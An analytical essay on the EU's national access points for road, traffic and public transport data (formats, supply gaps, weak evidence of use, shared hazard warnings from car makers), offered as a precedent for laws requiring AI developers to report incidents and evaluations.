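# EU transport data access points as a precedent for AI incident and evaluation reporting

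## What a national access point is, and how it differs from a reporting channel

A national access point is a digital interface through which an EU member state provides access to data about its roads, traffic and public transport. Every member state now has one. Road authorities, transport operators, toll companies and car makers hold the data. The intended users are companies and public bodies that run navigation services, digital maps and journey planners. EU law requires the access points and prescribes common formats for much of the data.

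Lawmakers face a comparable task with artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete with one another and know more than anyone else about how their systems fail. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require them to report certain incidents to public authorities. The transport scheme is about a decade older, so its record shows what can happen after a law has created an interface and set a format. How relevant that record is to AI depends on how closely an access point resembles a channel for reporting to a regulator.

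### From the ITS Directive to the access points

Intelligent transport systems (ITS) apply information and communication technology to road transport, traffic management and the links between roads and other modes of transport. Examples in CROW's *ITS-Directive* (2026), a Dutch non-profit's guide for road authorities, include journey planners, intelligent traffic lights, live traffic information and automatic emergency calls. The framework law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2010/40/EU* (2010), usually called the ITS Directive. The two institutions wanted to end "fragmented and uncoordinated" national deployment and make services continue across borders.

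The Directive itself contained few technical rules. It listed six priority actions and empowered the European Commission to adopt a delegated regulation for each. A delegated regulation is a detailed, binding rule made under a power granted in a law. Member states kept the right to decide whether to deploy a given system, but any system they deployed had to follow the common specifications.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) describes how four of these regulations led to the access points. The Commission adopted two in May 2013, one on information about safe and secure truck parking and one on warnings of road hazards, which drivers should receive free of charge where possible. It adopted a third, on real-time traffic information, in December 2014, and a fourth, on multimodal travel information, in May 2017. Multimodal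 travel information means timetables, stops and similar data across several modes of transport. Automatic emergency calls have their own regulation, but those data go from the car to an emergency call centre. For the sixth action, the reservation of truck parking, the Commission concluded that no rules were needed for now.

Article 3 of both the traffic and the multimodal regulation requires each member state to set up an access point, as the Bulgarian Ministry of Transport's *Legal framework* notes. A country may use one access point for all four kinds of data. The Commission later extended the traffic rules to the whole public road network in 2022 and added live data, such as disruptions, to the multimodal rules in 2023.

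### A database or a catalogue

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/1926* (2017), the multimodal regulation, allows an access point to be a database, data warehouse, marketplace, repository, register or web portal. In practice there are two basic models. In a central database, holders deliver their data to the access point and users collect them there. In a catalogue, holders enter only a description of each dataset (its metadata) and a link, and the data stay where they are. In Austria, for example, the mobility technology agency AustriaTech instructs data holders to record the metadata of their datasets on the national portal. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/670* (2022), which replaced the earlier traffic regulation, expressly permits an access point to refer users elsewhere without hosting anything.

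Whether an access point is a central database or a catalogue affects what anyone can later find out about how the data is used. The operator of a central database can check incoming files and count downloads. With a catalogue, data may pass directly from holder to user, so the operator may know only that a listing exists.

Aifantopoulou, Mylonas and colleagues (2020), in *National Access Points for Intelligent Transport Systems Data*, rank access points by how much they do with the data. The simplest passes on raw data. The second level checks incoming data against standard models and formats, the third bundles data by region, mode or provider, and the fourth also tests quality and rejects data that fails. They argue that an access point must at least bundle data, and that EU law aims at the fourth level because it provides for national assessment bodies. Practice has fallen short of that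 aim. The European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States' 2025 ITS reports* (2026) reports that architectures vary, that a few traffic access points have only very basic features, and that most member states did not actively check traffic data for compliance during the reporting period.

The benefit of an access point is easiest to see from an app developer's perspective. Aifantopoulou and colleagues imagine a truck driver with a valuable load who needs one app for road conditions, weather and secure parking. Without an access point, the app's developer has to find each data holder, negotiate terms, judge the quality of the data and convert incompatible files, then start again whenever a source proves unsuitable. With an access point, the developer searches a single site and obtains data that an assessment body has checked and the operator has harmonised. The scenario is hypothetical,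 so it doesn't show how well any working access point performs, and it assumes that the data are available.

Many of the organisations that supply data also use it. The 2022 traffic regulation lists the data holders as road authorities, road operators, toll operators, companies that hold data generated in vehicles, businesses involved in recharging and refuelling, and traffic information services. Most of them are also listed as users, as are makers of digital maps. Private holders do not have to give their data away. They can attach a licence, and the European Commission added that the rules should not oblige service providers to share data with each other, though they remain free to make commercial deals. Public authorities can request vehicle data for tasks such as traffic management, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

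### Availability, accessibility and the 2023 amendment

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2661* (2023), which amended the ITS Directive, distinguishes available data from accessible data. Data are available if they exist in a digital machine-readable format, and accessible if people can request and obtain them in such a format. A speed limit recorded only on paper is neither available nor accessible. A rail timetable in a company's own computer system is available, but it becomes accessible only when others can get it. This gap exists in practice. European Commission staff observed that rail and air timetables and tariffs usually exist in digital form already and should be on the access points.

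Before the amendment, the duty covered only data that already existed in digital form. The delegated regulations did not require anyone to start collecting data or to digitise paper records, so an authority that kept its speed limits only on paper did not have to supply them. In its study for the 2022 revision, the Commission considered requiring holders to create missing data, but ruled this out from the start because the Directive did not give it the power to impose such a duty. The study also found that live data on road conditions and traffic covered a limited share of the network, and that digitising processes or installing sensors would require high investment.

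The legislators themselves could go further, and in 2023 they required member states to ensure that data are available wherever the "underlying information" exists, in any medium, and that the data are accessible through the access point by the same date. A weather warning that an authority issues by radio or on an overhead sign counts as underlying information, so the authority's country must ensure that a machine-readable version exists too.

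Annex III of the amended Directive lists the data types, the roads and the deadlines. For many types it gives two dates. From the first, new or changed information must become data without delay; by the second, the backlog must follow. CROW illustrates this with one-way streets in Dutch cities. A traffic decision from 2018, published at the time in the official gazette, must be available digitally by the end of 2027, whereas a decision taken on 1 June 2026 must be digital immediately. Where information goes out of date quickly, as with road closures, there is no duty to digitise the backlog. The main deadlines all fall on 31 December:

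| Data | Where | New or changed information | Older information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits, vehicle size and weight limits, tunnel and bridge access, overtaking bans for trucks | Core trans-European road network | 2025 | 2027 |
| The same | Rest of the trans-European network, other motorways, busier primary roads, major cities | 2026 | 2028 |
| Road closures, lane closures, roadworks | Core network | 2025 | No duty |
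| The same | Rest of the trans-European network | 2026 | No duty |
| Location, safety and equipment of secure truck parking | Core network | 2025 | 2026 |
| Free spaces in secure truck parking | Whole trans-European network | 2027 | No duty |
| Slippery roads, obstacles, wrong-way drivers and similar hazards | Trans-European network and other motorways | 2025 | No duty |
| Reduced visibility, exceptional weather | Trans-European network and other motorways | 2026 | No duty |
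| Location and accessibility of stations and stops | Major cities | 2026 | Date not set in the 2023 text |
| The same | Entire transport network | 2028 | Not before 2032 |

Under the stronger duty, authorities must convert information they already have, but the amendment does not require them to install roadside equipment to gather more, nor does it specify when to issue a warning. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a snowfall that leads to a traffic warning in one region but not in another. Both regions can comply fully, so a complete set of warnings is not a complete record of dangerous weather, and comparing the two regions would partly measure how readily each issues warnings.

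### Publishing and reporting

A national access point is an interface through which many holders publish transport data. In principle, anyone with a use for the data can take them, subject to the holder's terms. A reporting channel is a form, portal or machine connection through which a company sends required information to an authority. Typically a few companies report to one authority, and the contents are often confidential.

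The transport scheme also has reporting channels. In Austria, a data holder must complete and sign a declaration that it complies with the traffic regulation, separately from listing its datasets. Member states must also report to the European Commission every three years on a common template, but the 2025 reporting still had gaps. According to the Commission, some countries had difficulty providing the mandatory financial indicators and sometimes could not separate spending on intelligent transport systems from general spending on roads.

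The difference between the two kinds of interface matters most for finding and using data. A catalogue helps an app developer who does not know which of many bodies holds a dataset. It offers little of this help to a regulator that supervises a handful of AI companies and already knows whom to ask. A common format would still help the regulator, because comparing incidents at two companies poses much the same problem as working with two incompatible parking datasets.

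Access points and reporting channels also differ in demand. Nobody has to visit an access point, and a navigation company may prefer data it collects itself or buys elsewhere. The Commission tried to address this in 2022 by requiring service providers to include traffic regulations and circulation plans in their services wherever an access point offers them. A regulator has demanded the reports it receives and presumably intends to read them, so evidence that access-point data are little used, or that nobody has measured their use, doesn't necessarily apply to reporting channels. But if an official only files an incident report, it has not been put to operational use, meaning that data regularly feed a working service or an authority's decisions.

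Omissions may well be harder to detect in a reporting channel than in a national access point. A driver who reaches a closed road that the navigation system shows as open has found an error, and the 2022 regulation strengthened the arrangements for telling data holders about inaccuracies. If a developer leaves an incident out of a confidential report, the authority may have no other source for it.

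The comparison with AI holds best for the supply of data. In both fields, a law can create an interface and prescribe a format without ensuring that holders supply the data, and someone has to check whether they comply. Evaluation data are the results of tests of a model's capabilities or behaviour, and the conditions of those tests. As with the transport rules, a duty to hand over existing data would cover only the tests that a developer has chosen to run. A company may also have to judge whether an event is serious enough to report, just as a road authority decides whether snow warrants a warning, so two companies with the same events could file different numbers of reports.

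### Four stages from interface to use

An interface can exist with very little data passing through it, so any such scheme needs separate tests of whether the interface exists, whether data holders follow the common format, whether they supply the data, and whether anyone uses it operationally. Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next.

An example with invented rates shows how losses accumulate. Suppose a law covers 1,000 items of data. A working interface exists for 90% of them, which leaves 900. Holders put 60% of those into the common format (540), actually supply half of these (270), and users put 20% of what they receive to operational use (54). The result is

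0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.054,

or 5.4% of the data, although none of the first three rates is below one half. Completing the interface everywhere would raise the result only to 6%. Doubling the rate of use would raise it to 10.8%.

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any country or scheme. Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one is a share of the items that passed the previous stage. In practice, an item can fail a stage and still be used, since a determined user can convert a file that isn't in the common format. The calculation also weights every item equally, which is tolerable for speed limits. But a single incident report can matter more than hundreds of others, so a low share of reports in use would not by itself show that a reporting channel had failed.

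## Road and timetable data: common formats, uneven supply, uncertain use

Road data and timetable data have problems at different stages between the interface and operational use. The common format for road data is the main one used across the EU, but supply varies by country and by type of information. Public transport data follows the common formats less consistently, and a simpler rival format is widely used. For both kinds of data, the evidence on use is either old or limited.

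### From a closed bridge to a navigation app

Suppose a regional road authority closes a bridge for repairs from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A navigation app can steer drivers around the bridge only if the authority records the closure, converts the record into a format others can read and publishes it. The company behind the app must then find the data and trust them enough to act on them.

A road authority may never create a digital record of a closure. A contractor might report it by telephone, or a small town might only put up a sign. In consultations for the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021), a study of options for amending the ITS Directive, the city of Hamburg and two transport associations said that collecting, preparing and sharing data for every road was a challenge, especially for smaller cities.

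If there is a record, the authority's software converts it into DATEX II, the European standard for exchanging traffic information between road operators, traffic control centres and service providers. A DATEX II record of the closure contains the type of event, its start and end times, its location, and an identifier with a version number, so that a later message can amend or cancel it. Location causes particular difficulty. The authority may know the bridge by road number and kilometre, while the navigation company's map divides the same road into segments of its own. The record therefore needs a location reference that both can decode, such as coordinates or a code from a shared table, and a mistake can put the closure on the wrong carriageway. A file can meet the DATEX II standard and still close the wrong road. (For lasting features of the road, such as a new speed limit, authorities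 can send changes to map makers in a companion format called TN-ITS.)

The authority then delivers the data to the national access point or, where the access point is a catalogue, enters a description and a link. A useful description covers the publisher, area, format, update frequency and terms of use. The metadata standard mobilityDCAT-AP gives these descriptions a common structure, so a company can search the listings of several countries in the same way. If the description is vague or the link is out of date, the company may never find the feed, even if the data is good.

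Even a company that finds the feed may not need it, because navigation services also use floating-car data, the positions that moving vehicles transmit at short intervals. *Harmonization of National Access Points to Intelligent Transport Systems data* (Mylonas, Mitsakis and colleagues, 2022) compares these data with data from roadside equipment. Floating-car data cover a wide area at low cost, but a few vehicles may have to represent all the traffic on a road. Roadside equipment can be more accurate, but it covers less of the network and costs more to install and maintain. Ten minutes without a car are strong evidence of a closure on a busy bridge but very weak evidence on a quiet one at night, so an official record would probably add most on minor roads.

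Finally, the company matches the closure to its own map, compares it with its other sources and recalculates the route. Unplanned closures need to be reported quickly. Slovenia told the European Commission that between 2018 and 2025 it cut the time it needs to detect an incident from six minutes to three, and the delay in informing users from three minutes to one. Planned closures allow more time, but if the repairs finish early, at 3 a.m., and nobody updates the record, the app will send drivers on a needless detour for another two hours.

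A road closure shown correctly on a driver's screen is weak evidence that anyone used the access point. The navigation company could have inferred the closure from missing traffic, heard of it from other drivers or obtained the data from the road authority under a private arrangement. Download counts can also understate use, because a company can find the feed through the catalogue without the catalogue recording a download.

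### Timetables, live delays and GTFS

Public transport data are shared in a similar way, but in two formats instead of one. NeTEx (Network Timetable Exchange) covers what an operator plans in advance: stops, lines, days of operation, departure times and, if the operator includes them, fares and step-free access. SIRI (Service Interface for Real-time Information) covers what happens on the day. If the 8.15 bus is running seven minutes late, the operator's server sends a SIRI message that identifies the journey and gives the new arrival time.

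A journey planner has to match SIRI messages to NeTEx timetables. If they identify the 8.15 bus by different codes, the planner can't connect a reported delay to the timetable. The same problem arises when companies serving the same station use different codes for it. According to the European Commission, preparatory work has begun on common identifiers for access nodes, the Directive's term for places such as stations, stops and airports where passengers can board. Combining modes of transport adds another complication. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment cites a 2016 study that found a separate exchange protocol for each mode and none that covered them all.

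The General Transit Feed Specification (GTFS), a popular alternative to NeTEx, began in the United States in the mid-2000s, when the transit agency in Portland, Oregon, worked with Google to put its timetables into an online trip planner. A basic GTFS feed is a set of plain text tables of stops, routes and departure times, and many journey planners accept it. An extension covers live delays. NeTEx can describe much more, including complicated fares and station layouts, which makes NeTEx data harder to produce.

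GTFS could therefore slow the adoption of NeTEx while helping timetable data reach travellers. An operator whose GTFS feed already appears in its passengers' apps may see little reason to pay for a second export in NeTEx. Its data would then be in use but not in the common format. Software can convert GTFS into NeTEx, but the result will lack any detail missing from the original, such as the route from the street to the platform.

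It is unclear how far this explains the situation in the EU. The European Commission says adherence to NeTEx and SIRI is inconsistent and falls short of what the multimodal regulation requires, but it doesn't attribute the problem to GTFS or compare the number of feeds in each format. It expects a coordination project to help systematically monitor which standards the access points use.

### The reports of 2025, stage by stage

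Member states had to report on their data and services by March 2025, and the European Commission published its analysis in April 2026. Its main findings were as follows:

| Stage | Road traffic data | Timetables and other travel data |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | All member states have one; a few have only very basic features | All member states have one; two are at an early stage |
| Common format | DATEX II predominates | Adherence to NeTEx and SIRI is inconsistent |
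| Common metadata standard | One quarter of member states | One third of member states |
| Supply | Broad for road closures on the trans-European network, uneven for traffic rules | Significant gaps in some countries, though the trend is improving |
| Compliance checks | Most member states reported none | Very little information on enforcement |
| Use | No indicator | No indicator |

The interface is the most complete stage. In 2021 the European Commission noted that Bulgaria was the only member state without an access point for multimodal data, and Bulgaria has since set one up. Adoption of the common formats and the metadata standard, mobilityDCAT-AP, lags behind. About seven member states, a quarter of the total, use mobilityDCAT-AP for road data. TISGRADE, an EU-funded project running from 2025 to 2028, aims to introduce it in 13. If none of the 13 has it yet, the total for road data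 would rise to about 20, still leaving out about a quarter of member states.

Road closures are among the better-supplied data types. Most member states reported broad availability across the trans-European road network, although a few had no such data. Data on traffic rules is patchier, even in countries with advanced systems. France and Slovakia had only static data on speed limits. Austria had no data yet on temporary restrictions in tunnels and on bridges. The Netherlands reported complete data on its environmental and zero-emission zones but none on other zones with special traffic rules.

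According to the European Commission, data on the location of public transport access nodes, such as stations, are available for 37% of the entire transport network. Information on their accessibility and the paths inside them is often missing. Many travellers can manage without this information, but a wheelchair user may need it to plan a journey.

The national notes in the European Commission's analysis suggest that the gaps vary with the type of operator. Portugal had complete location data for rail, metro and trams, between 20% and 30% for buses, and none for air, sea and inland waterways. Ireland's figures left out airports, and the Dutch figures left out ferries. One member state covered all of its public truck parks but only 20% of the private ones. This pattern would be expected if the cost and effort of supplying data were a serious obstacle, because a national railway is a single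 organisation with one timetable system, while buses and private parking may involve dozens of small businesses.

Some data may be missing because organisations do not know the law requires them to publish it. More organisations, of more kinds, now publish multimodal data, and in many countries this growth followed efforts to contact them and explain their obligations. Ignorance of the law is a less convincing explanation for missing rail and air timetables that are already digital, and the Commission thinks further enforcement may be necessary for these.

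The first deadlines under the 2023 amendment fell after the reports were due, and the deadline for access nodes across the whole network is the end of 2028. The 37% therefore shows how much remains to be done, but doesn't by itself show a breach of the new duty. The older duty to share existing digital data, however, applied throughout.

The figures also come from the governments themselves, and their quality varies. Greece roughly estimated the coverage of its access nodes in proportion to population or to the network. For several indicators, the European Commission could not tell whether a zero meant that a country had no service or had sent no information. The Commission recorded an average availability of 52% for multimodal data in 2021, when only eight member states had reported on it. That average is not a reliable baseline for the later figure of 37%, because the two cover different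 countries and different data.

Enforcement is weaker than the rules suggest. Most member states have appointed an authority to assess compliance for traffic data, but some are still choosing one and others have not started. A few carried out an assessment during the reporting period or were preparing one, for example by letting data holders declare their own compliance. No member state reported an active check for truck parking. The European Commission reports no fines or other penalties in this area, so a bus company that ignores NeTEx may well expect none for now.

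### The evidence on use

The main official finding on use is seven years old. The European Commission's *Ex post evaluation of the Intelligent Transport Systems Directive 2010/40/EU* (2019) concluded that use of the data from access points was "still relatively low". It identified one possible exception, the fixed road attributes that companies use to update digital maps, and suggested that the reason was that navigation was one of the few services that already worked across the EU before the Directive. If that is right, data from the access points was used most where customers for it already existed.

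The evidence behind the conclusion was limited. Part of it came from a workshop with the operators of access points in ten member states, who reported that data providers had shown little interest in advertising their data and services there. That finding concerns supply and doesn't show how many companies used the available data. Ten national authorities answered a separate request for information. The national reports contained examples of use, but from countries that had built access points early, such as Germany with its data marketplace and the Netherlands with its National Data Warehouse. In its summary table, the European Commission rated the evidence on specific impacts as insufficient to draw a conclusion.

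The evaluation's dates also limit the finding. It covered 2008 to 2017, and the Commission adopted the multimodal regulation only in May 2017. "Relatively low" therefore describes road data in the scheme's early years, and is weak evidence about timetables or about road data today.

In the evaluation, the European Commission named a lack of trust, high expected costs, and unclear benefits for data providers as reasons organisations hesitate to share. Unclear benefits are probably the hardest of the three to resolve. When an authority publishes a road closure, the drivers who avoid it save time and the navigation company has a better product, but the authority pays for the software and staff. The Commission made a related point about transport technology generally, which companies and authorities may delay investing in when much of the gain goes to others. Commercial secrecy was another obstacle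 in the 2016 study of multimodal data that the Commission cited in its impact assessment.

In that impact assessment, the Commission repeated the finding of low use and added that very little beyond static network information had been shared. But the indicator it cited for this measures the availability of dynamic data on the access points, which is again a matter of supply. It can't show whether dynamic data are used where they are available.

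In 2022, Mylonas and colleagues, who were involved in the access points, gave further reasons for low use. They argued that too few people have the specialised knowledge of formats and exchange protocols needed to use the data, and that transport organisations, apart from a few large ones, struggle to adapt long-standing practices to data exchange. If they are right, a common format can itself be a barrier for a small company or town that has nobody who can work with it.

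A second paper from the same research centre in Greece makes the most direct statement that the data go unused. Mylonas, Stavara and Mitsakis (2023), in *All you need is data*, write that the integration of access points with operational practice "remain[s] limited" and that the data do "not seem to be directly connected" to services and applications. They offer no download figures, survey or interviews in support. The claim serves as an introduction to five planned applications, of which three would use the Greek access point and two would work across borders:

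- a dashboard of traffic conditions on Greek motorways for the companies that run them
- messages to equipped vehicles, based on what Greek road operators show on electronic signs
- a map of traffic data from several European countries
- an exchange of traffic management plans between countries
- a record of how extreme weather affects traffic in Greece

Mylonas and colleagues intended to demonstrate prototypes when they presented the paper. Their proposals show what researchers thought was missing in 2023, at least in Greece, but not how often companies in countries such as Germany or Sweden were already taking data from their own access points. The paper adds little more than an informed opinion to the 2019 evaluation as evidence of low use across the EU.

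Member states now report on a common set of indicators, which fall into three groups. The first covers deployment, such as the share of the network with traffic sensors or real-time traffic information. The second covers changes in travel times, crashes and carbon dioxide emissions, and the third covers public spending. None of the indicators counts downloads, registered users or services that rely on access-point data, so these more recent official figures do not settle how much the data is used.

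Some of the indicators are closely related to use but do not measure it. A country can report that real-time traffic information covers all its motorways even if every service draws on floating-car data. According to the European Commission's analysis, the Polish city of Tarnów cut a journey from 42 minutes to 25 after installing or improving its systems, but the figures do not link the improvement to an access point. In a Dutch survey, 70% of respondents believed that digital travel and route information had shortened their journeys, but they presumably did not know or care where their apps got the data.

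Individual operators may well keep their own statistics, even if only of visits and searches, but these would be hard to add up without a common definition. One download by a navigation company that passes a national feed on to millions of drivers matters more than a thousand downloads by curious students.

### Projects, quality ratings and a duty to use the data

The EU has responded mainly by funding cooperation between the access points. The largest project was NAPCORE, the National Access Point Coordination Organisation for Europe, which ran from 2021 to 2025. A separate project, Data4PT, promoted the public transport standards from 2020 to 2024. NAPCORE-X, which involves all member states, continues the work of both from 2025 to 2027. The European Commission puts the EU's contribution to the three projects at €23.5 million at most. That is about €870,000 per member state over roughly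 eight years, on top of what each country spends on its own access point. By comparison, the EU provided more than €850 million between 2014 and 2025 to deploy intelligent transport systems.

The projects have produced tools including mobilityDCAT-AP, a shared dictionary of data types, a reference architecture for access points, and templates with which data holders can declare their compliance. Mylonas and colleagues listed further aims at the outset, including common procedures for random inspections and clearer terms for re-using data. In its review, the European Commission credits the projects with a crucial role in developing effective and harmonised tools, which seems plausible because the metadata standard now in use came out of NAPCORE. But the Commission also found little active inspection in the member states, so the common procedures have so far had little practical effect.

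NAPCORE has also tried to find out why data are missing. In mid-2024 it ran a survey on how to speed up data provision, and in March 2025 it held a workshop with POLIS, a network of European cities and regions. Local authorities matter more now that the rules on traffic data cover the whole public road network. POLIS's account of the workshop, *Understanding urban data provision in the NAPs*, points to a need for clearer guidance on the regulations, better data quality and stronger engagement from cities. The request for clearer guidance came more than a decade after the first of the regulations, which suggests that the rules themselves are part of the problem for a town with a small traffic department.

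A navigation company that has been misled by one bad feed has good reason to ignore the next, and quality ratings are meant to address this. The 2022 traffic regulation requires cooperation on minimum quality requirements, and 14 member states and associated countries formed a task force to do this. In 2025 the task force contributed to a five-star rating specification for real-time traffic information, published by the Traveller Information Services Association, an industry body. TISGRADE is meant to add tools for validating datasets and a feedback loop through which companies can report faults to public authorities. Both are new, and the European Commission does not yet report results from either.

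The strongest remedy is the 2022 duty on service providers to include the official traffic rules and circulation plans available on an access point. The European Commission notes that they may not charge end users extra for this. A city that bans lorries from a residential street and publishes the ban can therefore expect navigation services to take account of it, even if the street would be a faster route. The rule addresses the weak demand that the 2019 evaluation described and gives authorities a reason to publish.

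The duty, however, applies only to data that are already on an access point, and traffic rules are the category of road data whose supply the Commission found uneven. In the Dutch case, a service provider could include the environmental zones but would find no data on the others. The closed bridge may fall outside the duty, because the Directive lists road closures under the state of the network, separately from traffic regulations. The regulation also takes effect in stages until the end of 2027. When the European Commission wrote its 2026 analysis, the task force was still consulting industry on how to process and include the data. The analysis gives no figure for how many services comply.

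Germany's plans for truck parking would create demand in a different way. As of the 2026 analysis, the government was still planning to collect live data on free spaces along all federal motorways and publish it through its access point, so that it could stop installing roadside boards that show the same information. Truck drivers would then depend on apps and in-vehicle systems that use the data, and the authority would have a strong interest in keeping the feed accurate because it would have no boards to fall back on.

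### How accurate is "formats without use"?

"Formats without use" overstates how far the transport scheme has established common formats and how clearly the evidence shows a lack of use. DATEX II, the format for road data, comes closest to being an established common format. The common formats for public transport are only partly in place, and most member states have not reported adopting the common metadata standard for either road or public transport data. The phrase also leaves out the problem of supply, which the Commission has documented far better than any problem of use.

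The second half rests mainly on the 2019 evaluation. Even then, digital maps and the two countries with early access points were exceptions. Since then, all member states have completed at least a basic interface, more organisations have begun to publish data, and the EU has obliged service providers to use some of it. Use has probably grown as a result, but by an unknown amount. A more defensible summary is that every member state has an interface and most road data has a common format, but supply is uneven and the EU's official indicators do not measure use.

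The remedy for low use depends on its cause. If companies ignored the data even when holders supplied them completely and reliably, the access points would be solving a problem that companies did not have, and a better format would not help. If companies stay away because the data have gaps, enforcement and support for small data holders should come first. The two causes can also reinforce each other, because a developer who finds a bus operator's feed poor has little reason to return, and without users the operator has little reason to improve it.

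Road closures would be a good place to test whether gaps in supply limit use of the data, since most member states already report broad supply on the trans-European network. If navigation companies rarely use the official closure data even there, gaps in supply are unlikely to be the main reason. The test requires usage figures that the common reporting template does not collect, and the next national reports are due in 2028.

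## Hazard warnings from competing car makers

Road authorities may be the last to hear about black ice, although they usually know about planned closures first. The first sign may come from a passing car whose wheels slip. If the car has a mobile connection, its manufacturer can know within seconds. A warning would help every driver further back, but most of them drive cars of other makes.

Hazard warnings are the transport case closest to AI, because the companies that hold the data are rivals and each learns of events that the others and the authorities may not see. The EU has regulated these warnings since 2013 but has not made clear whether car makers must supply data. Some share data anyway under a private contract, and doing so now counts in their favor in Europe's main consumer safety rating for cars.

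### What the 2013 regulation requires, and of whom

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 886/2013* (2013) lists eight hazards:

- temporarily slippery roads
- animals, people, obstacles or debris on the road
- accident sites that nobody has secured yet
- short-term roadworks
- reduced visibility
- wrong-way drivers
- blocked roads without proper protection and signs
- exceptional weather

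The regulation applies to the trans-European road network outside major cities, and each member state decides which sections need a warning service. On those sections, road operators "and/or service providers" must detect hazards, collect data on them and share that data through an access point in DATEX II or a compatible format. A warning gives the location and type of hazard and, where appropriate, driving advice. The provider must withdraw the warning when the hazard has gone. Drivers should get these warnings before any other traffic information.

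A service has to cover only "at least one" of the eight categories, so these duties are lighter than the list suggests. On a literal reading, a service that warned only of roadworks would qualify.

The written rules require strict checks. Road operators, service providers and traffic broadcasters must declare their compliance to an independent national body. That body must inspect a random sample of the declarations, ask for proof and report the results every year.

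The regulation does not define "service provider", and it mentions the car industry only once, in an introductory passage about keeping drivers' data anonymous. A map company that sends ice warnings to drivers looks like a service provider, and a car maker that shows warnings on its dashboards arguably is one too. But a car maker whose vehicles register wheel slip only to control the brakes may have no duty, because the regulation covers data that a company collects to provide the warning service.

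The European Commission now accepts that the regulation is unclear about vehicle data and about each party's role, rights and obligations. It attributes this partly to technical change since 2013. The 2022 traffic regulation explicitly names companies that hold vehicle data among the data holders.

### The arguments over compulsory sharing

The dispute became public in 2020, when the European Commission was preparing to revise its separate rules on traffic data. HERE Technologies, a mapping company, argued at length against compulsion in *National Transport Commission Discussion paper on Government Access to Vehicle-Generated Data* (2020), a letter to an Australian agency that repeated much of what the company had already told the EU.

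HERE doubted that the law could or should force companies to share vehicle data. It argued that manufacturers had invested heavily, that business models were still developing, and that compulsory sharing would harm those models and might put customers off. HERE wanted sharing to remain voluntary, under commercial contracts, and suggested that road authorities could save money on sensors under the road by buying data from cars instead. 5GAA (2020), an association of car makers and telecommunications companies, opposed extending the rules in almost the same words.

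HERE attached a statement it had written with three competitors, Be-Mobile, Inrix and TomTom, which raised a more practical problem. The four companies license much of their data from others and in most cases have no right to redistribute the resulting feeds. They also complained that the data from many public authorities were too poor to use.

HERE sells the data services that it wanted authorities to buy, so it had a financial interest in the outcome. Its argument is also weaker for hazard warnings than for traffic data in general. The company opposed any extension beyond "safety-essential vehicle data". It said the 2013 regulation already covered those data, but did not specify who had to supply them. A duty to share reports of ice would probably cost the industry less revenue than a duty to share traffic speeds, which navigation companies sell. Lawmakers could also avoid much of the licensing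 problem by placing the duty on the car maker that first collects the data.

The main argument for a mandate is that car makers learn of hazards sooner when they pool their data. To take invented figures, suppose 30 cars an hour cross an icy bridge at random intervals, one in ten comes from a particular maker, and every car detects the ice. That maker will wait 20 minutes on average for its first report. If several makers who together account for half the cars share their reports, the average wait falls to four minutes. On a motorway with 3,000 cars an hour, sharing cuts the average wait from 12 seconds to about two, which hardly matters. A cautious service would wait for a second report before warning anyone, but sharing would still be most valuable on quiet roads.

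ASECAP (2025), which represents toll-road operators in 17 countries, wants the car industry, telecoms operators and traffic information providers to have the same obligations to supply data. Its members already provide safety data free of charge, so they would benefit if others had to do the same. But ASECAP does not think a mandate would be enough. Good data are expensive to produce, and ASECAP considers a duty to give them away a hindrance unless someone is responsible for the cost. It also wants clear rules on liability and a way to prevent other services from contradicting road operators' measures. For example, an app might send drivers onto a road that the operator is trying to clear.

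A mandate would reach companies that prefer to stay out of a voluntary scheme, but it would be hard to enforce. When an authority sees no warnings for a stretch of road, it can't easily tell whether a manufacturer's server held a report of ice there last night.

### Broad coverage with little private data

In their 2025 reports, 17 member states said their hazard warning services covered more than 90% of the trans-European road network and other motorways. Three reported less than 30%, and seven reported none. According to a European Commission report, services now operate on 83% of the trans-European network by length. The Commission counts six countries without a declared service in that report and seven in the accompanying staff analysis, without explaining the difference.

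High coverage is weak evidence that car makers supply data, because a road operator with cameras, weather stations and patrols can cover a country's motorways by itself. Coverage is also a poor measure of how many hazards a service detects. Slovakia has data on slippery roads and reduced visibility only from November to March, and Cyprus was still planning to start collecting data in 2026, with software that analyses video.

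Private data are much scarcer. The European Commission found a continuing lack of hazard data from private companies on the access points, and noted that this coincided with few compliance checks and enforcement measures in the national reports. It suggested that the 2013 regulation's unclear wording could be one reason. That seems likely, because a national body can hardly inspect a car maker's declaration if it is unclear whether the car maker must submit one.

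The 2023 amendment has made the gaps more urgent for governments by setting a first deadline of the end of 2025 for making hazard data available. The Commission concluded from the national reports that some countries still had significant gaps to close. This duty falls on member states, but the best evidence of a hazard may be on a private company's server.

### How Data for Road Safety works

Some car makers already share such evidence through the Data for Road Safety scheme. *ERTICO-ITS Europe activities relevant to Mobility Data Infrastructure* (Csepinszky, 2025) traces the scheme to a data task force that European transport ministers, the Commission and industry partners launched in Amsterdam in February 2017. A trial followed in June 2019, and in October 2020 the partners signed a multi-party agreement, a single contract with the same terms for all of them. ERTICO, a partnership of companies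 and public bodies that promotes intelligent transport systems, now chairs the scheme.

The scheme has no central database. A report of ice passes through a chain of members:

1. A car detects that its wheels are slipping and sends a message to its manufacturer.
2. The manufacturer gives other members access to the report, usually in SENSORIS, a format for data from vehicle sensors.
3. An aggregator cleans the reports from different makes and converts them to a common form.
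4. Another member, the "creator", combines them with other sources, such as a road authority's weather stations, and produces a warning in DATEX II.
5. A service provider sends the warning to drivers.

The agreement has three main rules. Members do not pay each other for data. They may use the data only to create safety warnings, so a navigation company can't use a car maker's reports to improve its commercial traffic service. A member that receives something must also contribute something, which the partners call reciprocity.

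The ban on other uses probably matters as much to rivals as reciprocity does. A car maker that reports an icy bridge gives away little of commercial value, but the same feed could show a competitor where its cars drive and how many are on the road. The ban lets the car maker share the warning without giving up the right to sell the rest of its data.

Members can contribute services instead of data. Autovista24's *Deploying data to improve road safety* (2020) describes the exchange as safety data in return for services. A map company can therefore qualify as a member by turning raw reports into warnings, so the number of members is a poor guide to how many companies supply data from cars.

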